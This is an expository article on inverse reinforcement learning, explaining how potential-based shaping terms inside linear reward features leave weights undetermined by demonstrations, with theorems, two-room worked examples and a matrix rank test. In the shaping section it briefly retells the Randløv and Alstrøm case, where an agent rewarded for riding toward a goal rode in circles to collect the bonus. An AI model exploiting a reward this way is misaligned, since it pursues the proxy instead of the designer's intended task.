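# Potential-based shaping inside linear reward features: when demonstrations cannot fix the weights

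## Linear rewards, demonstrations and potential-based shaping

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It represents the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to every move the agent can make. Many methods write this function as a weighted sum of features that an engineer chose beforehand, and estimate the weights from demonstrations. Potential-based shaping changes a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. With some features, changing the weights can amount to this kind of shaping. The old and new weights then explain the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations from the same environment do not help to choose between them.

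### States, actions and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, an agent in state s picks an action a. It then moves to a next state s' with probability P(s' | s, a) and receives a reward r(s, a, s'). The transition probabilities P are called the dynamics. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1.

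A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its value V_π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π from then on. The Q-function Q_π(s, a) is the expected sum for an agent that first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state. Written without a subscript, V and Q stand for the value and the Q-function of an optimal policy, and Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

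Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q(s', a') ]

The expectation is over the next state s'. In each state, an optimal agent picks an action with the largest Q. Its behaviour therefore depends only on how the Q-values of actions compare within each state, so adding 100 to Q(s, a) for every action a in one state s does not change the behaviour an observer sees.

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a known reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from an expert's behavior. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the data as a fixed log of the expert's states, actions and next states, without the rewards. The expert might be a driver in traffic, a physician choosing treatments or a worker weighing job offers. Econometricians have studied problems like the worker's for decades as "dynamic discrete choice". In the simplest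 version, the learner also knows the dynamics and the discount factor, so only the reward is unknown.

Demonstrations leave the reward badly underdetermined. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and called the existence of so many "degeneracy". They proposed a heuristic that prefers, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward but gives no evidence that the demonstrator had the chosen reward in mind.

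### Rewards as weighted sums of features

A linear reward has the form

r(s, a, s') = w·φ(s, a, s') = w₁φ₁(s, a, s') + … + wₖφₖ(s, a, s')

where the features φ₁ to φₖ are fixed functions and the weights w₁ to wₖ are what the learner estimates. The feature span is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce.

A state-only feature φ(s) depends only on the current state, such as whether a car is in the middle lane. A state-action feature φ(s, a) can also depend on the action, such as braking hard. A transition feature φ(s, a, s') can depend on the next state as well, such as how much closer the car has come to its exit. When the dynamics are known, averaging a transition feature over next states gives a state-action feature. Replacing the transition feature with this average doesn't change any Q-function, because the Bellman equation already averages over s'. The replacement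 is valid only for those dynamics, since the same transition feature can have a different average in another environment.

Ng and Russell introduced linear rewards because a learner cannot fit a separate reward for each state when the state space is very large or infinite. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added an argument about how people think of tasks. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could list these aims, but did not believe they could confidently specify the right weights, even though both could drive. The engineer therefore chooses the features, and the learner infers their weights from demonstrations.

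Linearity also gave them a guarantee. Under a linear reward with state features, the expected value of a policy is w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals that the policy collects:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

A policy whose totals match the expert's therefore earns as much as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Suppose there are k features, each between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. Then 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories are enough for the algorithm to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1−δ. This bound does not depend on the number of states. In one test, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng used one feature for each of 64 square regions, so they had 64 weights to learn instead of more than 16,000 separate rewards.

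The guarantee is about performance, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. This matters a good deal to someone who wants to learn from the weights what the expert cares about, but hardly at all to someone who just wants a policy for the environment of the demonstrations.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did read them that way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted a linear reward to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. Twenty-two features recorded the type, speed and number of lanes of each segment and the kind of turn at each junction. They used one weight vector for every destination and converted the weights into seconds, which made the penalty for a left turn or a mile of local road easy to understand. On held-out trips, the model's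 most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

This is good evidence that the features capture something about route choice, but weaker evidence for the individual weights, because any other weight vector that predicted the same routes would have scored the same. Ziebart and colleagues called recovering the exact weights an "ill-posed problem".

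### The shaping theorem

Potential-based shaping comes from work on a different problem, speeding up reinforcement learning. If the true reward arrives only at the end of a long task, a designer may add smaller rewards along the way to guide the agent, but these can backfire. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) retells a case that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

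In a simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back then total −1 + 3 − 1 = +1. Without discounting, an agent can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step away from the goal fixes this, because the round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

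Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) formalized this repair as a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A potential is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Its shaping term is the reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for moving from s to s'.

**Theorem.** The rewards r(s, a, s') and r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) have the same optimal policies.

The result holds for any potential, even one unrelated to the task, and for every original reward and all dynamics. The γ in the shaping term must be the agent's own discount factor. With finitely many states and γ below 1, no further condition is necessary. Without discounting, the proof assumes a final state that every policy reaches with probability 1 and that gives no reward afterwards, and the value formulas below also need Φ to be zero there. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies.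 Ng and colleagues proved conversely that any other change to the reward can alter which policies are optimal in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment.

The proof takes a few lines. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of ( Q(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ]

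The potential Φ(s') does not depend on a', so it can move inside the maximum. The line then becomes the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. For γ below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the Q-function of the shaped reward is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it preserves the ranking of actions, and the optimal policies stay the same. Taking the maximum over actions shows that the optimal value changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s).

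For example, suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or switch. Each step that starts in B gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The potential function has Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
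| Stay in B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | −5 | −4 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

The two reward columns suggest different preferences. Under the original reward, the agent prefers being in B, while under the shaped reward it seems to prefer entering B and to be strongly averse to leaving. But under both rewards, switching is better than staying by 0.9 in A, and staying is better than switching by 0.9 in B, so an observer who sees only the agent's actions cannot tell which reward it has.

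### The telescoping sum

A second way to see the result is to add up the shaping terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Discounting the term at step t by γᵗ gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears twice, with a plus sign as the end of one move and a minus sign as the start of the next, so the two cancel. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the trajectory goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the last state's term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount.

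This argument does not assume that the policy is optimal. As Klassen notes, V_π becomes V_π − Φ and Q_π becomes Q_π − Φ for every policy π, so the gap between a policy's value and the optimal value is the same under both rewards. If a trajectory stops after finitely many steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. This term can differ from one ending to another, so final states need careful treatment.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

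Real demonstrators are not perfectly optimal. A model in which the driver always takes the best road gives zero probability to a single wrong turn, and one such turn in the data rules out rewards that are otherwise excellent. Many current methods assume instead that the demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The entropy of the action choice in s, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), is largest when all actions are equally likely, so the bonus favours some randomness. The policy that maximises the combined sum is the soft-optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its equations:

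Q_soft(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s') + γV_soft(s') ]

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp Q_soft(s, a), summed over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp( Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s) )

The second line replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version. The third makes better actions exponentially more likely but still gives every action some chance. Kang proves that the standard econometric model, in which a person maximises reward plus a random shock to each option, leads to the same three equations when the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with suitable mean and scale.

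Shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy alone as well. Subtracting the same number from every Q_soft(s, a) in a state subtracts that number from V_soft(s), so Q_soft − Φ and V_soft − Φ solve the equations for the shaped reward:

log Σ exp( Q_soft(s, a) − Φ(s) ) = V_soft(s) − Φ(s)

exp( [Q_soft(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V_soft(s) − Φ(s)] ) = π(a | s)

So potential-based shaping changes neither the best action nor the exact probability of each mistake. Gleave and Toyer allow a positive multiplier on the reward in their theorem for optimal policies but not in the one for soft-optimal policies, because larger rewards outweigh the entropy bonus and make choices more decisive. We can therefore learn something about the size of the rewards from a noisy demonstrator that we can't learn from a perfect one, but we learn no more about the potential.

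The taxi model gives the same result through the telescoping sum. Ziebart and colleagues made the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total undiscounted reward. Suppose they had added a twenty-third feature, the net height gained along each road segment. Over a whole trip, this feature adds up to the height of the destination minus the height of the start, whichever route the driver takes. Its weight would multiply the exponentials for all those routes by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to 1. More driving data would therefore not help determine the weight.

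Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) state in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, a learner cannot use demonstrations from an optimal agent to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions unless it restricts the class of rewards it considers. A linear reward is such a restriction. With k features, the learner has only k weights to find, and most potentials produce shaping terms that no choice of weights can reproduce. The height feature is an exception because it makes the shaping term a weighted sum of the features, and an engineer could include it without noticing this.

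## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal

Some methods for learning weights require the expert's actions to be optimal under a candidate weight vector. Others compare feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng did, and maximum-entropy methods calculate the probability of the demonstrations under the weights. Adding a shaping term to the reward does not change the result of any of these tests. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, shaping accounts for nearly everything about the reward that the demonstrations leave undetermined.

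Suppose some vector d turns the features into a shaping term, so that d·φ(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every move. Changing the weights from w to w + c·d then adds c times the shaping term to the reward. For known dynamics, it is enough that the two sides agree on average over next states:

E[ d·φ(s, a, s') | s, a ] = γE[ Φ(s') | s, a ] − Φ(s)

The right-hand side is an expected shaping term, and we call a vector d an ambiguous direction if it satisfies the equation for some potential. In the taxi example, where γ is 1, changing only the weight on net height gained moves the weights in an ambiguous direction. From here on, we assume that γ is below 1, the potential is bounded and the process never ends. Episodes that end, especially at varying times, need separate treatment.

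### An agent with nothing to decide

Imagine an agent whose only reward is a shaping term. By the telescoping sum, its expected total from state s onwards is −Φ(s), whatever it does:

Q_π(s, a) = V_π(s) = −Φ(s) for every policy π and every action a

The difference Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is the advantage of action a, meaning how much the agent gains by taking a now instead of following π. If the reward is just a shaping term, every advantage is zero. Conversely, if every advantage is zero under even one policy π, the Bellman equation gives an expected reward of V_π(s) − γE[V_π(s') | s, a], which is the expected shaping term for the potential −V_π. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a matching equivalence for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

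### Requiring optimal actions

For a linear reward, the Q-function of the expert's policy π is itself a weighted sum, Q_π(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a). Here ψ(s, a) lists the expected discounted feature totals of an agent that takes a in s and then follows π. If the expert takes action a* in s, constraints like Ng and Russell's require

w·[ ψ(s, a*) − ψ(s, a) ] ≥ 0 for every other action a

Substituting d for w gives −Φ(s) + Φ(s) = 0, so moving the weights along d does not change the left-hand side. Each margin keeps its size as well as its sign, so Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins does not settle whether to use the old weights or the new ones. In the two-state world with A and B, both margins were 0.9 before and after shaping. A program that still returns a single weight vector uses some other rule to select it, such as a penalty on large rewards.

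### Matching feature totals

The expected feature totals μ(π) of any policy satisfy

d·μ(π) = −E[ Φ(s₀) ]

The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy, so the right-hand side is a constant. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights that make the expert's value w·μ exceed that of other policies by as much as possible. A component of w along d adds the same amount to the expert's value as to every other policy's, so it does not change the difference.

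### Maximising the likelihood

Maximum-entropy methods choose the weights that make the demonstrated behaviour most probable. For a linear reward, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, gives the slope of the log-likelihood for each weight as the demonstrated total of that feature minus the total that the current model predicts. At the best weights the two totals are equal, so maximising the likelihood also achieves feature matching.

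The likelihood of the demonstrated actions is constant along an ambiguous direction d. Because shaping preserves the soft-optimal policy, w and w + c·d give the same likelihood for any weights w and any scalar c.

The curvature of the log-likelihood is therefore zero too, which is why more data does not help. Its average, the Fisher information, measures how precisely data can locate a parameter. When the weights of a soft-optimal agent move in some direction ξ, log π(a | s) changes at a rate equal to the advantage of a under the reward ξ·φ. The information from one demonstration about that direction is the expected squared advantage, summed over its steps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive this formula for tasks of fixed length. In an ambiguous direction every advantage is zero, so any number of demonstrations carries no information about it.

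Guarantees about learning speed cannot cover flat directions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. But they weight the error in each direction by its curvature and assume that this curvature is always positive. If one direction is flat, their result can cover only the others.

A program's design determines the value it returns for the weights' component along a flat direction d. Gradient ascent on the likelihood leaves that component at its initial value, while a penalty on the squared length of the weights sets it to zero.

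With limited data, a program that matches feature totals can keep changing the weights along d until a penalty or a limit stops it. Suppose the demonstrations happen to begin in states of higher potential than the model's starting states. The demonstrated total of the shaping term is then lower than any policy in the model can achieve, so no change in the weights can close the gap. The likelihood of actions given states does not change along d, so maximizing it does not push the weights in that direction. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show, the two criteria agree when data is unlimited, but chance variation in the starting states and transitions can make them disagree in a finite sample.

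### One reward for each value function

Whether anything besides shaping goes unnoticed depends on the demonstrator. A soft-optimal demonstrator gives away a great deal, because any two actions in the same state satisfy

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − Q_soft(s, b)

The policy therefore determines the difference in Q_soft between any two actions in a state, but not the overall level of Q_soft in that state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this to describe all the rewards that fit the policy.

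**Theorem.** Take finitely many states and actions, known dynamics, a known γ below 1 and a policy π that gives every action positive probability. For each function v that assigns a number to every state, exactly one reward r(s, a) has v as its soft value function and π as its soft-optimal policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[ v(s') | s, a ]

There can be at most one such reward because log π(a | s) equals Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). Writing out Q_soft and rearranging gives the formula. The formula always works because v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward, since the action probabilities sum to 1, and for γ below 1 the equation has no other solution. Cao and colleagues also allow an entropy bonus with a weight other than 1, which then multiplies log π(a | s).

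The world with states A and B shows how different the fitting rewards can look. Under the original reward, a soft-optimal agent moves to B, or stays there, with probability 0.711. Three choices of v give three rewards for this one policy:

| Move | Probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (12.41, 13.41) | Reward if v = (12.41, 8.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.289 | −1.24 | 0 | 0 |
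| Switch from A to B | 0.711 | −0.34 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stay in B | 0.711 | −0.34 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Switch from B to A | 0.289 | −1.24 | 1 | −4 |

The pair in each heading gives v(A) and v(B). With v = (12.41, 13.41), the formula returns the true reward, and with v = (12.41, 8.41), it returns the shaped reward from the earlier example. With v = (0, 0), the reward is the logarithm of the policy. An agent with this reward never needs to look ahead, because the expected future is worth zero in every state.

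If two rewards, with value functions v₁ and v₂, fit the same policy, subtracting the second formula from the first cancels log π(a | s) and leaves the expected shaping term for the potential v₂ − v₁. So in a fixed environment, two rewards r(s, a) produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by an expected shaping term. Ng, Harada and Russell's converse was weaker. It showed only that any other change to the reward alters the optimal policies in some environment, which need not be the one where the demonstrations took place.

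Cao and colleagues confirm the size of the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward r(s, a) consists of nk numbers. The policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. They make up 1/k of the total, which is half with two actions and a tenth with ten. One of these free numbers is harmless for most purposes, since a constant potential only adds a constant to every reward.

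When the reward is linear, demonstrations can leave far fewer numbers free. Two weight vectors produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when their difference is an ambiguous direction or changes no expected reward, as happens with duplicate features. So if the only expected shaping term in the feature span is zero, none of the n numbers is free.

The ambiguity does not matter for comparing policies in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward that fits the demonstrations gives the same difference in value between any two policies, including policies nobody has demonstrated, so even the reward log π(a | s) is enough for this comparison. According to the paper, the exact reward matters for other purposes, such as predicting behaviour under new dynamics or a new discount factor, or interpreting the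 reward itself.

### Earlier and more general results

Econometricians reached a similar conclusion nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues. Rust had shown in 1994 that choices in dynamic discrete choice models do not, in general, determine the utilities. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much more information is needed to determine them.

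In Magnac and Thesmar's main model, a person chooses among several alternatives in each of two periods and receives a utility plus a random shock. If the discount factor, the shock distribution, the current utility of one reference alternative and the value of that alternative in the second period are all fixed, exactly one set of utilities for the other alternatives fits the observed choice probabilities. Different assumptions lead to different utilities that fit the same choices equally well. If only the discount factor and the shock distribution are known, the numbers assigned to the reference alternative remain free, one per state in each period. This matches the later count of one free number per state. Magnac and Thesmar do not describe this freedom as shaping, but Kang restates their result in those terms.

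Their proof also works for shocks that do not follow the Gumbel distribution, so the softmax formula is convenient but not essential. The proof relies on a known noise distribution, which lets an observer convert choice probabilities into exact gaps in value between actions. They also recall Manski's finding that, for any discount factor, some model in which the person ignores the future predicts the same choices. The reward for v = (0, 0) in the table is an example.

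Later work removes the restriction to finitely many states. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove that the formula of Cao and colleagues gives all the rewards that fit the demonstrations for general state spaces, with discounting and finitely many actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also allow continuous actions, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by an expected shaping term plus a change that affects only a set of state-action pairs with probability zero.

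This extra freedom applies to states that no policy can reach and actions that the expert never takes. With finitely many actions, a soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so the freedom is limited to unreachable states. With continuous actions, the expert has zero probability of picking any given exact value. For example, a reward of a million for turning the steering wheel by exactly 2 degrees would not change a driver's demonstrations.

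For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the directions of zero curvature are exactly those that leave the distribution of trajectories unchanged. These directions are the same at every weight vector, so an engineer who knows the dynamics can find them before collecting any demonstrations by computing the curvature at any convenient weights.

### Experts who never make mistakes

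An expert who always takes a best action reveals which action has the largest Q-value but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards that fit such an expert. Choose any function Ψ of the state to serve as the new value function. Each best action must satisfy

E[ r(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') | s, a ] = Ψ(s)

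and for every other action the left-hand side must be smaller than Ψ(s), by any amount.

If each state has one best action, this leaves n free values and n(k − 1) gaps that can be any positive numbers. The total is nk, the same as the number of entries in the reward. A perfect expert's choices therefore limit the reward but fix none of its entries. Shaping changes Ψ and keeps the gaps, so it is only part of this freedom.

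Suppose that, in the world with states A and B, one feature marks each step that starts in B and another marks staying in A. Their weights are w₁ and w₂, with true values 1 and 0. No nonzero combination of these features is an expected shaping term, so a soft-optimal expert's behaviour determines both weights. An optimal expert, however, always heads for B and stays there, which shows only that w₁ is positive and w₂ is below 0.9w₁, apart from ties, so the weights (1, −100) would produce the same behaviour.

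Even with a perfect expert, the weights can move any distance along an ambiguous direction, forwards or backwards, without breaking a constraint. The only other directions that allow this leave every expected reward unchanged. Along any remaining direction, some gap between the expert's action and an alternative changes steadily and eventually has the wrong sign. Better features or a wider range of visited states may reduce the rest of the ambiguity, but neither helps with an ambiguous direction while it remains in the feature span.

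Perfect experts may also avoid states they could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in those states are unconstrained, except that they must not make it worthwhile for the expert to go there.

### Results that need a noisy demonstrator

When reward features include a shaping term, demonstrations leave the weights ambiguous, whether the demonstrator is optimal or soft-optimal. In either case, a wrongly chosen potential can do harm in a new environment.

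To conclude that weights are unique because the feature span contains no shaping term, a learner must know the exact gaps in value between actions. Proofs that state-only features, a second environment or an anchor action (one whose reward is known in advance) can determine the reward, exactly or up to a constant, also require these gaps. A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals them, as does a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who applies the softmax formula to the ordinary optimal Q-function. Skalse and colleagues prove that both demonstrators leave the reward ambiguous up to shaping and changes to r(s, a, s') that preserve its average over next states.

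Recovering the scale of the reward also requires knowing how noisy the demonstrator is. Doubling both the reward and the weight on the entropy bonus leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, so demonstrations alone cannot distinguish a demonstrator with strong preferences from one who chooses with little noise.

If the reward is unrestricted, demonstrations also cannot confirm that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, because any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward log π(a | s). A linear reward with few features can fail to fit the demonstrations, but the cause may be a missing feature rather than a wrong noise model.

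## When a feature span contains a shaping term

Computing the curvature of the likelihood is one way to find ambiguous directions in advance. With finitely many states and actions, linear algebra on the features, the dynamics and the discount factor also finds these directions and shows how many there are.

### The condition in matrix form

Suppose there are n states, m actions and k features. If we list the nm state-action pairs in a fixed order, a reward r(s, a) becomes a column of nm numbers. Three matrices describe the rest, each with one row per state-action pair:

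- F has one column per feature and contains the feature values. If a feature depends on the next state, its column contains averages over next states.
- P has one column per state. The row for (s, a) contains the probabilities of the next states.
- E also has one column per state. The row for (s, a) has a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere.

The weights w produce the reward Fw, so the feature span consists of all combinations of F's columns. If we write a potential Φ as a column of n numbers, PΦ averages it over next states and EΦ copies each state's potential to all the actions in that state. The expected shaping term is therefore

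DΦ, where D = γP − E

and the shaping space consists of all combinations of D's columns. For linear rewards, the result of Cao and colleagues becomes a condition on the weights.

Two weight vectors w and w' lead to the same soft-optimal policy if and only if F(w − w') = DΦ for some potential Φ.

In other words, the ambiguity in the reward Fw is the overlap between the feature span and the shaping space.

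Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove a more general statement in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a convex class of rewards contains at least one explanation of the expert's behaviour, the explanations within the class are the intersection of that class with the set of all possible explanations. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) prove the same for linear rewards in tasks of fixed length.

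The 2023 paper also shows how much the condition depends on the entropy bonus. If the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus other than entropy, or obeys a safety constraint, rewards that differ by more than shaping may explain the same behaviour. A shaping term still adds the same total to every policy, so every ambiguous direction stays ambiguous, but other directions may become ambiguous too.

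### Counting the directions

When γ is below 1, different potentials have different expected shaping terms. Suppose that DΦ = 0, which means that Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s') | s, a] for every state and action. Let M be the largest absolute value of Φ, reached at some state s. The expected value of Φ(s') lies between −M and M, so the equation at s implies M ≤ γM, which is possible only if M = 0. The columns of D are therefore linearly independent, and the shaping space has dimension n.

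The dimension of the overlap between two linear spaces is the sum of their dimensions minus the dimension of the space they span together. Let [F D] be the matrix with the columns of F followed by those of D. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, so

dimension of the overlap = rank F + n − rank [F D]

If the features are linearly independent, rank F is k and each reward in the overlap comes from exactly one change of weights, so the formula gives the number of independent ambiguous directions. Working with features instead of states can greatly change this number, although Cao and colleagues remark that it does not significantly change the problem.

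A constant feature always adds one ambiguous direction. If the potential is c in every state, the shaping term is γc − c on every move, so a constant reward of 1 is the shaping term for the potential −1/(1−γ), or −10 if γ is 0.9. This direction is harmless in a process that never ends, because raising every reward by 1 raises the value of every policy by 1/(1−γ) under any dynamics. Constants are easy to include by accident, for example when the agent can only stay or switch and each action has a feature that marks it, since the two features then add up to 1.

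Sometimes the number of features alone forces an overlap. Since [F D] has nm rows, its rank is at most nm, so k independent features have at least

k + n − nm = k − n(m − 1)

ambiguous directions. A policy consists of n(m − 1) independent probabilities, so an overlap is unavoidable when there are more weights than probabilities to fit them to. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) reach the one-state version of this limit in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. They study a player who responds to a fixed opponent with softmax probabilities, and show that no amount of data can determine k weights if the player has k or fewer actions. Some combination of the features then has the same average value for every action. With one state, the shaping space contains only constants, so the two results agree.

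Most applications use far fewer weights than the limit. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, with four actions, the limit is 49,152 weights, and they used 64. Below the limit, features with randomly chosen values would almost certainly have no overlap with the shaping terms. But engineers do not choose features at random, and two sensible features can be enough to create an overlap.

### Redundant features

Features can also be linearly dependent, so that Fd = 0 for some nonzero d. The weights w and w + d then produce the same reward for every state-action pair, whereas a shaping term changes the reward but not the behaviour. A grid with one feature per region, plus a constant, has this dependence because the region features already add up to 1. The direction d satisfies the condition above with a potential of zero, but the overlap formula does not count it. Replacing rank F with k in the formula counts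 every direction that leaves behaviour unchanged for either reason.

Shaping terms need different treatment from redundant features. Deleting a redundant feature does not change the feature span, but deleting a feature to remove a shaping term shrinks the span, which may then no longer contain the true reward.

Redundancy can also depend on the dynamics. Suppose a door sticks, and attempts to change rooms succeed eight times in ten. One feature marks attempts and another marks successes. The success feature averages 0.8 times the attempt feature, so a weight of 1 on successes gives the same expected reward as a weight of 0.8 on attempts. If someone repairs the door, the two expected rewards differ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of change "S'-redistribution", because it moves reward between possible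 next states without changing the average.

### The two rooms

In the earlier example, states A and B can represent rooms. The agent can stay or switch, both actions always work, and γ is 0.9. The table gives four features and the two columns of D.

| Move | In B | Switches | Constant | Ends in B | D, column A | D, column B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
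| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |

Under any reward the first three features can produce, switching earns the same amount more than staying in both rooms. Under an expected shaping term, switching in room A earns 0.9(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) more than staying there, and switching in room B earns 0.9(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) more. These amounts are equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), so the only shaping terms in the span of these features are constants. The formula gives the same result, since F has rank 3, [F D] has rank 4, and 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour therefore determines the weights on "in B" and "switches", but not the weight on the constant feature.

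Now add "ends in B". The last column of the table equals −1 times "in B" plus 0.9 times "ends in B", which is the shaping term for a potential of 1 in room B and 0 in room A. F now has rank 4, and 4 + 2 − 4 = 2, so there is a second ambiguous direction, (−1, +0.9) on "in B" and "ends in B". Moving along it from the true weights gives rewards such as these, with zero weight on the other two features:

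| Weight on "in B" | Weight on "ends in B" | Φ(B) of the added shaping term | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Likes being in B |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Likes arriving in B or staying there |
| −4 | 4.5 | 5 | Dislikes being in B but likes ending up there |

All three give the same soft-optimal policy, and the last row is the shaped reward from earlier.

The first two rows match because of timing. A step that ends in B is always followed by a step that starts in B, and a payment of 1 on that next step is worth 0.9 now. Paying 0.9 on arrival therefore comes to the same as paying 1 a step later. The only difference is an extra payment of 1 to an agent that begins in B, and it receives this whatever it does. In discounted totals over a trajectory,

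steps starting in B = (1 if the first step starts in B, otherwise 0) + 0.9 × steps ending in B

Each state has a balance equation of this kind that holds on average over trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) use these equations to describe which visit frequencies a policy can achieve. The columns of D are the coefficients of these equations, up to sign. So the features contain a shaping term when, for a given starting state, the balance equations fix some combination of the feature totals regardless of what the agent does.

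The demonstrations still determine one weighted sum of the two weights. In every row of the table, 0.9 times the first weight plus the second equals 0.9. In general, soft-optimal behaviour determines a weighted sum v·w if and only if v·d = 0 for every ambiguous direction d. A researcher could therefore report this sum with a margin of error, but not either weight alone. Requiring both weights to be nonnegative would narrow the candidates to the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 0.9), but the weights would still be undetermined within that segment.

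These two features are enough to cause the overlap. Without the constant and "switches", F has rank 2, [F D] has rank 3, and one ambiguous direction remains, even though the counting limit allows two weights here.

### Running the test

A practitioner can carry out the whole check as follows.

1. List the actions and the states that the agent can reach, and write down P and γ. As Skalse and Abate note, one can simply delete unreachable states.
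2. Fill in F, averaging any feature that depends on the next state.
3. Compute the rank of F. If it is below k, delete redundant features until the remaining columns are independent, and reduce k to match.
4. Form D = γP − E and compute k + n − rank [F D]. If the result is zero, a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy determines every weight.
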